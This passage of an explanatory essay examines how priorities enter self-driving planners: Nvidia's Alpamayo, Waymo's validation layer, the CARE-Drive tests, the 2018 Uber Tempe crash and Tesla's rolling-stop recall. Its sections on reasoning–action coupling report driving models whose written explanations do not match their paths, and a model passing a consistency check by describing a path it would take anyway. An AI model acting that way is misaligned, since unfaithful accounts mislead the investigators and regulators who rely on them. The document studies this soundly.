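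Chang and colleagues also changed one rule to require only the vehicle's centre, rather than the whole vehicle, to stay on the correct side of the road. This reversed the rulebook's preference in 69 pairs, although the ranking had not changed. Like the slopes in the Delft scores, the definition of a violation partly determines what the vehicle does.

### Who supplies the estimates and the limits

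Both methods depend on estimates that could be wrong. The Munich planner accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for errors in detecting them. Geisslinger also notes that the planner's predictions spread beyond the edges of the road, which makes it underestimate the probability of a collision. Using a rulebook to compare plans in advance requires the same kind of prediction.

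One advantage of the rulebook is that, after a crash, a regulator can apply the rules in their original form to what happened, without relying on the manufacturer's probabilities. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a designer could start from a regulator's rulebook and add risk measures and tolerances for planning. But in the pedestrian example, the same ranking could lead to any of the four plans depending on those additions, so a regulator that published only the ranking would leave the choice of plan to the designer.

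The 247 survey participants influenced how the Munich planner shares out risk. Geisslinger writes that society should set the limit on acceptable risk, and uses one in ten million only as an example. A separate set of weights determines how much risk the vehicle takes to keep up its speed. Geisslinger found these weights by experiment while building the planner that ignored risk, and kept them fixed throughout the tests. The survey did not ask about them, so the vehicle's move to pass the scooter was based on an engineer's judgement of what the lost time was worth.

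## Planners that learn from data and explain themselves in words

Anyone with the Munich planner's code can look up how heavily it penalises lost speed. A planner that learns from examples may contain no such number. In the purest form, called end-to-end driving, a single neural network takes in camera images and produces a path. Training adjusts the network's parameters, possibly billions of them, until its paths resemble those human drivers took. No parameter represents the cyclist's safety or the solid line, and no list ranks one above the other. If the drivers in the examples usually crossed the line to pass a slow cyclist, the network will probably cross it too.

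People still put goals into such a planner, but less directly. They choose which driving it copies and what later training rewards. They can also fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want, or add a separate program that rejects unacceptable paths. Some makers train the model to write a reason before it produces a path. This might make the planner's priorities visible again, but only if the written reason is connected to the manoeuvre.

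### How goals enter Nvidia's Alpamayo

The chip company Nvidia develops Alpamayo, a family of driving models that carmakers can adapt. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version, which takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then generates a path for the next six seconds.

Nvidia trained the planner on 80,000 hours of recorded driving from 25 countries. To teach it to give reasons, the company prepared 700,000 video segments with written explanations. A labeller looks at the two seconds before a manoeuvre and notes what could have influenced it, such as a traffic light or a parked lorry. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, picks what the car did from a fixed list of 15 decisions, and joins cause and decision in a sentence. AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of these labels, and people wrote or checked roughly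 a tenth. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so each explanation is an outsider's guess.

The labelling instructions contain several value judgements. Human labellers discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, so their idea of an unsafe pass affects what the model copies. The listed decisions include the "out-of-lane nudge", a brief and deliberate crossing of a lane line to leave more room around an obstacle. Labellers are also told to prefer immediate causes to background ones, for example a stopped car ahead rather than the red light that stopped it. The paper criticises older datasets for superficial explanations such as "due to traffic rules". On the proximity scale, the labels keep the reasons closest to the action and mostly leave out the distant ones. A label can show that the car moved left because of a parked lorry, but not why extra room mattered more than the lane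 line.

A later phase uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for the same scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score is a penalty on the path:

penalty = a × (distance from the human driver's path)² + b × (1 for a collision, otherwise 0) + c × jerk

This is a weighted sum, and the designer sets a, b and c. It has no term for traffic law or delay, so the path score reflects them only to the extent that the human driver's path did.

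Nvidia also has another AI model grade the explanation from 0 to 5 on how well it matches the label. A rule-based check then gives 1 point if the stated manoeuvre matches the path and 0 if it does not. Nvidia added this check because a model that had only imitated the labels could contradict its own driving. Reinforcement learning improved consistency by 37 per cent in Nvidia's tests. But a model can also pass the check by learning to describe a path it would have taken anyway.

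NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), which documents a version released in August, lists 34 billion parameters, about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million explanations. In November the company released a much smaller version that can run inside a car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the smaller version generates an explanation only when needed. This saves computing time but leaves routine manoeuvres without a stated reason.

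### The layer that Waymo keeps separate

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also relies mainly on learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the taxi to turn round when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even though the lane may be clear. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

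Waymo can train these components together, but the model also produces an explicit list of objects and lanes that other software can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Like the Munich planner's risk limit, this layer takes priority over saving time, but within the limits the learned model still determines how much room a cyclist gets.

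The validation layer is an AI system that uses reinforcement learning, so engineers may not have written all of its judgements by hand. Waymo also has a model called the Critic, which rates the driving on safety, lawfulness, smoothness and comfort. Its ratings feed back into training, so whoever sets the Critic's standards influences the balance between these four qualities. Waymo says that without a Critic the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". However, the company builds both from the same underlying model, so they could miss the same problems. Waymo's taxis have broken traffic rules on public roads.

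### Giving a model thirteen human reasons

Researchers cannot read a learned model's priorities directly, but they can change its inputs and see whether its decision changes. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CARE-Drive* to test the tracking condition on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which are general vision-language models, not driving planners. The team left out GPT-5.2, which was already available, because of access and cost.

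Each model received a written description and a simulator image of the cyclist on the road with double solid lines. The cyclist was riding at 13 km/h, and the vehicle had been following 10 metres behind for 24 seconds. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind, and explain its choice.

The basic prompt told the model only that it was the decision-making component of an automated vehicle. A longer version added a policy based on the thirteen reasons from the expert interviews. The model always had to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons, including legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness, against each other. Some prompts gave no reasoning instructions, some asked for step-by-step reasoning ("chain of thought"), and some asked the model to examine each option's benefits and risks ("tree of thought").

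Without the human reasons, no model recommended overtaking in any run. The table shows how many runs out of 30 ended in overtaking after the researchers added those reasons.

| Reasoning instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The policy clearly changed the answers, at least in the two larger models, most likely because a model that had treated the double line as binding now had instructions to weigh legality against efficiency and comfort. The researchers always supplied all thirteen reasons together, so which of them mattered cannot be determined from the counts. If the policy had ranked the law directly below physical safety, the models might well have stayed behind again.

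Suryana and colleagues treat overtaking as the correct answer because, they write, a clear majority of the experts recommended it, but only six of the eighteen had volunteered that view. For the rest of the study, the team used the prompt that produced this answer most reliably. This makes later agreement with the experts less impressive, and the team acknowledges that it selected the prompt for the decisions it produced, not for the quality of its reasoning.

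### Which circumstances changed the decision

The team then gave GPT-4.1 three versions of the scene, along with the thirteen reasons and tree-of-thought instructions. In half the runs, the prompt limited the explanation to a few sentences.

| Scene | Overtakes, no limit on explanation | Overtakes, a few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite lane empty, nobody behind | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming vehicle, 8.5 seconds to collision | 93% | 0% |
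| Opposite lane empty, vehicle behind | 40% | 3% |

With unlimited explanations, the model recommended overtaking more often when a car was coming than when the lane was empty. Suryana and colleagues treat the 93 per cent as strong agreement with the experts, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty lane. A margin of 8.5 seconds is generous by human standards, since drivers in a study they cite passed cyclists with an average of 3.3 seconds to spare. Even so, an oncoming car is not a reason to overtake. These answers also took almost 20 seconds on average, by which time the gap would have closed.

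For the main experiment, the researchers kept the picture of the oncoming car and varied the description. They combined five times to collision, three following times, a vehicle behind or none, a passenger in a hurry or not, and the two explanation lengths. That gave 120 combinations, each with 30 runs. They summarised the answers with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of overtaking:

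ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

Here p is the probability of overtaking. T is the time to collision and F is the following time, both rescaled from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, U is 1 if there is an urgent passenger, and L is 1 if there is a limit on the explanation; otherwise each is 0. When all five are zero, p is 12.4 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one factor.

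| Change | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Time to collision rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | 74.3% |
| A vehicle is waiting behind | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Following time rises from 12 to 24 seconds | 11.9% (not statistically significant) |
| The explanation must be a few sentences long | 0.2% |

The safety margin had a large effect in the right direction. A waiting vehicle also made overtaking more likely, as several experts would have wanted, but it had made overtaking less likely in the earlier scenes with an empty lane. The passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The experts had ranked the passenger low, which could justify ignoring the hurry but not staying behind because of it. The model hardly responded to following time, which represented both the cyclist's discomfort and the driver's delay, although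 the policy named comfort and efficiency.

The limit on explanation length had the largest effect. With the longest time to collision and a vehicle behind, the equation gives a 92 per cent chance of overtaking, which falls to 14 per cent when the explanation is limited to a few sentences. The length of an explanation is no reason for or against passing a cyclist, so it would not affect the decision of a system that satisfied the tracking condition.

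Suryana and colleagues also checked 360 explanations from the scene tests, and all of them included an acknowledgement that crossing the line was illegal. Some of those runs ended in overtaking and others in staying behind, so the mention of the law doesn't show how much the law influenced the decision. They accept that their method doesn't show whether a model uses the reasons internally.

### Whether the stated reason caused the manoeuvre

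A model could write a sensible explanation and produce a sensible path without basing the path on the explanation. In Alpamayo, the part that generates the path receives the camera information as well as the text, so it can work from the images alone.

*More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) tested whether written reasoning affects the plan by training driving models with and without it. Removing the reasoning made little difference to planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and route caused large drops. The study proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. However, comparing separately trained models does not show whether any one of them relies on the reasoning it writes.

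In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) let four driving models write an explanation, edited it, and generated a new path from the same images. If the text matters, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example, should move the path. Because any rewording might disturb a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked out the cameras to see how far each path could move.

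In Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the text of the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres for blanking the cameras. Rewriting the text moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, which could determine whether the car stops before a pedestrian crossing or on it. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded much more to deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler than to changing its meaning.

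A weak response to false text can make a vehicle safer. If someone inserts the statement that the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the vehicle should still stop. But because the text has little influence on what the vehicle does, its explanation is also a poorer guide to why it stopped.

Manalu and colleagues then checked whether the unaltered text described the path. When Alpamayo 1.5's text stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. For the older Alpamayo-R1, it did so in 59 of 121. The measure probably understates how often Alpamayo's text matches its path, because a car that moves left around a lorry and returns to its lane need not end up on the left. AutoVLA's path, though, ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset. AutoVLA's text therefore described the path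 fairly well, although changing the text's meaning hardly affected the path.

The team also edited the camera images to erase the object given as the reason in a model's explanation. The new explanations never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from a move to the right to a move to the left, while its path stayed about the same.

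Other experiments had similar results. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. The models' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their paths (r = −0.1). When the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with several contradictory ones, the path did not change at all. This result is stronger than Manalu and colleagues' but comes from a single scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that hiding an irrelevant object changed models' driving decisions about as often as hiding the relevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the relevant object was hidden.

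### What a designer can specify and an investigator can recover

If a learned planner passes a cyclist too closely, its designer can't point to the line of code that set the gap. The designer can still specify some things exactly, such as a minimum gap in a validation layer, and can influence the rest through examples and rewards. Waymo writes that its approach "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant", which comes close to conceding that nobody chose the trade-off between room and time. But people selected the data and set the Critic's standards, and they can be asked to justify those choices. They could also run the planner through thousands of simulated overtakes, measure how much room it gives up to save a second, and retrain it if that amount is unacceptable. Once they approve that figure, they have chosen the trade-off in much the same way as an engineer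 who types in a weight.

An investigator with the model and the sensor recordings could rerun the moment before a crash with the cyclist erased, or with a broken line instead of a solid one. This would show what the path depended on more reliably than the stated reason does. The investigator would also need the random numbers the planner used, because Alpamayo builds each path from random noise. To find out why the model had learned to drive that way, the investigator would need the training material too. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), Nvidia released the finished Alpamayo 1 but neither its driving data nor its training recipe. KE:SAI released both for its own model, which has only 68 million parameters and scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in Nvidia's simulator.

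NVIDIA's *LLM Info* claims that Alpamayo's explanations make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". The experiments on Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5 give this little support, since an auditor who read only the text would often get the direction of the manoeuvre wrong. Waymo instead checks the path itself. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk. Checking the path is the better approach because it works whether or not any explanation is true, although it doesn't explain a lawful, collision-free pass that frightens a cyclist.

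Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the model and another puts it in a car. NVIDIA describes trustworthy AI as a shared responsibility and tells developers to test and validate Alpamayo before deployment. The carmaker would then be responsible for a trade-off that it had measured, but that NVIDIA had trained into the model using driving examples NVIDIA selected. To satisfy the tracing condition, someone at the carmaker would have to know enough about those examples and their effects to accept responsibility for the way the car overtakes.

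## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In the last seconds before the collision, it followed explicit rules and limits that Uber's engineers had written and investigators could later read, rather than priorities hidden in a planner's billions of parameters. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes these rules and limits in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

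The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental software. Uber was aiming for level 4 automation on routes it had mapped in advance, but at this stage a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the vehicle had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand through lane. Herzberg was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crossing was 380 feet (116 metres) further on.

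### From first detection to impact

The software sorted every object it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and predicted where each would go. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the same investigation, explains that the software based these predictions on goals it assigned to objects. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along it. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either, but the software could project their movement forward if it kept recognising them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

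| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
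| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane | Plans to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Steering round is no longer possible; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

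The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away and tracked her until the crash. But each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it had no goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The software associated crossing the road with markings on the ground, like the imagined vehicle that slows down for the paint of a cycle lane.

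Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. Its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped out in front of the car. Uber had nonetheless left jaywalking out of its software's predictions.

### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber's software defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking force faster than 5 metres per second cubed (the limit on jerk). In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. If the hazard remained and braking within these limits could prevent the collision, the software braked up to them. If the hazard remained but such braking could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed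 the vehicle gently. It did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, although the nuTonomy engineers' rule on collision energy would have favoured doing so.

When the suppression began, the Volvo was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have taken nearly 27 metres to stop the car, so the software classed the collision as unavoidable. The police calculated that the tyres could have managed about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Full braking at that rate would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, but only if it had begun instantly.

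Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped fairly little. With a jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes more than a second to build up to 7 metres per second squared, and by a rough calculation the Volvo would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay and raising the jerk limit to 20, as Uber later did, would have reduced the impact speed to just over 20 mph. The jerk limit, though it sounds like a passenger comfort setting, was therefore at least as important as the delay, which drew most of the attention.

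Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist and might make an extreme manoeuvre. *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, an account of the preliminary findings in the trade magazine ISHN, says the aim was to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". This is a reason of safety as well as comfort, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles hit the back of Uber's self-driving test vehicles 25 times. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms, but they show that the test vehicles were at real risk of being hit from behind.

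The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in software still under development, but objected that Uber had also weakened the other safeguards. During the suppressed second, the software relied on the safety driver to brake, but it gave no alert when that second began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, so only a driver who was already watching Herzberg could have used the second to brake.

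The Volvo also had a factory system for warning the driver and braking automatically, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases it didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the system's maker, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

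### Who made each decision

People had made several decisions that left the software few options by the time it assessed whether to brake. The table assigns each decision to a level of driving, and extends Michon's strategic level from a single trip to the test programme.

| Decision | Level | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow tests with a safety driver without an application or safety review | Strategic | Arizona's state government |
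| Test at up to 45 mph, by day and night, with one employee per vehicle | Strategic | Uber's managers |
| Give pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and discard an object's history when its label changes | Tactical | Uber's engineers |
| Suppress braking for a second, limit its force and build-up, and never brake hard only to soften a collision | Operational | Uber's engineers |
| Switch off the factory braking system during automated driving | Operational | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation |
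| Look away from the road | Operational | The safety driver |

The decision to put only one person in each vehicle affected how much the other decisions mattered. Until autumn 2017, Uber had used two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet to make recording simpler, and the driver took on both tasks. Uber said this allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. A second employee might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have noticed a colleague watching a phone.

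Supervision from outside the vehicle was also weak. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

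Arizona set almost no conditions of its own for testing automated vehicles. A 2015 order from the governor required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct its movement if necessary. California had regulated such tests since 2014 and required companies to obtain a permit.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. In December 2018 the company resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

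Uber's engineers reversed most of the choices in the timeline. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. The technical conflict with Volvo's factory braking system had been real, but the two companies resolved it within nine months. Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system should control the brakes in an emergency, so the factory system could stay on.

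Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it and avoided her. This was the company's own simulation of a case its engineers had studied closely, so it shows little more than that they had fixed this failure. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, though only at speeds up to 25 mph.

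Arizona had changed nothing by the time of the final report in November 2019, so other companies could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive safety drivers, and asked Uber to finish its formal safety management system. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, and the agency closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024.

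### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its safety drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against their complacency, and it traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

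The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so the criminal case went first to Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office did not explain its reasons. Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the crash probably did not show this accurately.

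Prosecutors later charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog SF (2019) reported. The company also had to answer to investigators, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

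### The moral crumple zone and the driver's duty

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in a highly automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", even if they had little control over what happened. The human then seems to be the faulty part of an otherwise sound system.

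Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from earlier accidents. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft until it crashed. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. In Tempe, attention moved to Vasquez soon after videos of the crash came out. Within about ten days of the crash, the police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

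The NTSB's evidence supports much of this argument. The agency found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB correctly explains why a driver loses vigilance in such conditions, but then inexplicably names that driver as the probable cause. On this view, Uber gave one person a task that research had shown people do badly, and removed the colleague who might have helped.

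But Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, and Vasquez could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The available time was probably longer, since full braking could stop the car in little more than the distance it covered in a second.

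Vasquez had also neglected the task long before those seconds. A television show was streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Uber banned phones at the wheel, and Arizona law bans drivers from watching video. A driver's attention may drift on a dull route however hard she tries, but Vasquez chose to stream a show. Elish wrote before the final report, when it was still plausible that Vasquez had been looking at the tablet as part of her job.

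Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, combined the two positions in a concurring statement. He stressed that Vasquez knew the rule about phones, but called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised Uber for installing cameras that nobody monitored. His view is more convincing than treating her as either a scapegoat or the sole culprit. Her neglect was serious enough to hold her responsible, but it doesn't explain why only she was charged. If responsibility should be proportional to ability and authority, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, Uber's share was large, because the company controlled the braking rules, the staffing and the checks on its drivers.

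The tracing condition points to more than one person here. Vasquez had trained on the system's limitations and knew that watching the road was her job. Uber's managers knew that the software was unfinished and depended on an attentive driver, and they had already caught 18 drivers using their phones. They could foresee that eventually neither the software nor the driver would brake.

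## Tesla's rolling stops and selectable driving styles

Tesla's engineers, unlike Uber's, set out to make a car break the law, though in a small way. In October 2020 the company gave some customers' cars the ability to roll slowly through certain stop signs, and in early 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars to remove this feature. The cars were running FSD Beta, a trial version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Despite its name, this is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout.

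### Seven conditions for not stopping

At an all-way stop, every road into the junction has a stop sign, and the law requires each driver to stop completely before going on. Many drivers only slow to walking pace when nobody is about. Tesla described its version of this habit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car rolled through only if seven conditions held:

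1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility on the approach was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

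If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The designers had therefore made the conditions hard limits rather than terms in a weighted sum, so saving time could not outweigh the presence of a pedestrian the software had detected nearby. But Tesla did not tell the agency in this report what counted as "relevant" or "near", so readers can't tell how far away a cyclist had to be for the car to roll through a stop.

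Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on a recall on 20 January. It disabled the function with an over-the-air software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Tesla called the recall proactive on its customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, but the dates of the meetings suggest that the regulator had more to do with it than that word implies. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla wrote that it had decided a safety defect existed.

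### Whether an empty junction justifies breaking the rule

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" with the rolling stops, because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view and no cars or pedestrians, Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The limit Tesla gave the regulator was nearly three times as high. Musk was agreeing with a Tesla supporter who, according to The Next Web, had said that the slow roll was deliberate and made the ride more comfortable.

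In a statement that Krisher quotes, NHTSA replied that federal law bars manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". On this view, software that works as its designers intended can still be defective. The agency argued that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

Neither side had much evidence. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports connected with the function after 15 months of use. This is some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how often cars had rolled through a junction, a figure missing from the recall report. As a rule of thumb, if something has happened n times without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). A hundred thousand rolling stops without a crash would therefore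 be compatible with a true rate of about one crash in every 33,000. NHTSA gave no crash figures or test results in the recall documents and did not estimate how much the function increased the risk.

By a rough calculation, if a car brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, stopping completely takes about 1.25 seconds longer than rolling through at 5.6 mph, plus any time spent standing still. Rolling through therefore saves the occupants a second or two and gives them a slightly smoother ride.

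A full stop improves safety mainly by giving the sensors longer to find a pedestrian, the pedestrian longer to step back and the driver longer to brake. The car is back at 5.6 mph within 1.6 metres of setting off again, so a pedestrian whom the software never detects is in nearly as much danger as with a rolling stop. The extra time still matters because conditions 4 and 5 only cover people and cars that the software has detected, while a full stop also gives some protection to those it has missed.

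The Delft researchers' principle, drawn from expert interviews, would allow a vehicle to depart from the law only if doing so fully maintained safety and served the public, not just the occupants' convenience. A rolling stop might meet the safety requirement, but it almost inevitably fails the public benefit requirement, because the conditions that were supposed to make it safe also meant that hardly anyone was nearby to benefit, except perhaps a driver waiting behind.

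A better defence of the rolling stop is that human drivers expect it. If most cars roll through an empty junction, a car that stops completely may be hit from behind. One of the Delft experts made a similar point about keeping to the speed of surrounding traffic. The argument is plausible, but Tesla offered no collision data to support it. The benefit was so small that even a small added risk was a reasonable ground for a recall.

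In *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, a post on 4brad, the technology writer Brad Templeton called NHTSA's intervention a surprisingly bold use of regulatory power and "probably a terrible idea". If rolling stops are harmless at empty junctions, though, a legislature could permit them, much as British lawmakers made an exception for passing slow cyclists. The change would then apply to human drivers as well.

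A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. The faults included driving straight on from a turn-only lane and, again, not stopping completely (Fortune, 2023). This time NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests. According to PBS, the agency reasoned that software that lets a car exceed speed limits or cross junctions in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner" increases the risk of a crash. Tesla had received 18 warranty claims that might be related, but knew of no injuries or deaths.

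### What a driver chooses with a driving style

The first of the seven conditions gave the driver a part in the decision. In early 2022, FSD Beta users could choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. Chill kept a longer distance from the car in front and changed lanes for speed less often. CarExpert reported that Assertive kept a shorter distance and changed lanes more often to stay at the speed limit. Tesla advertised Assertive's ability to roll past stop signs. Average came between the two. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others.

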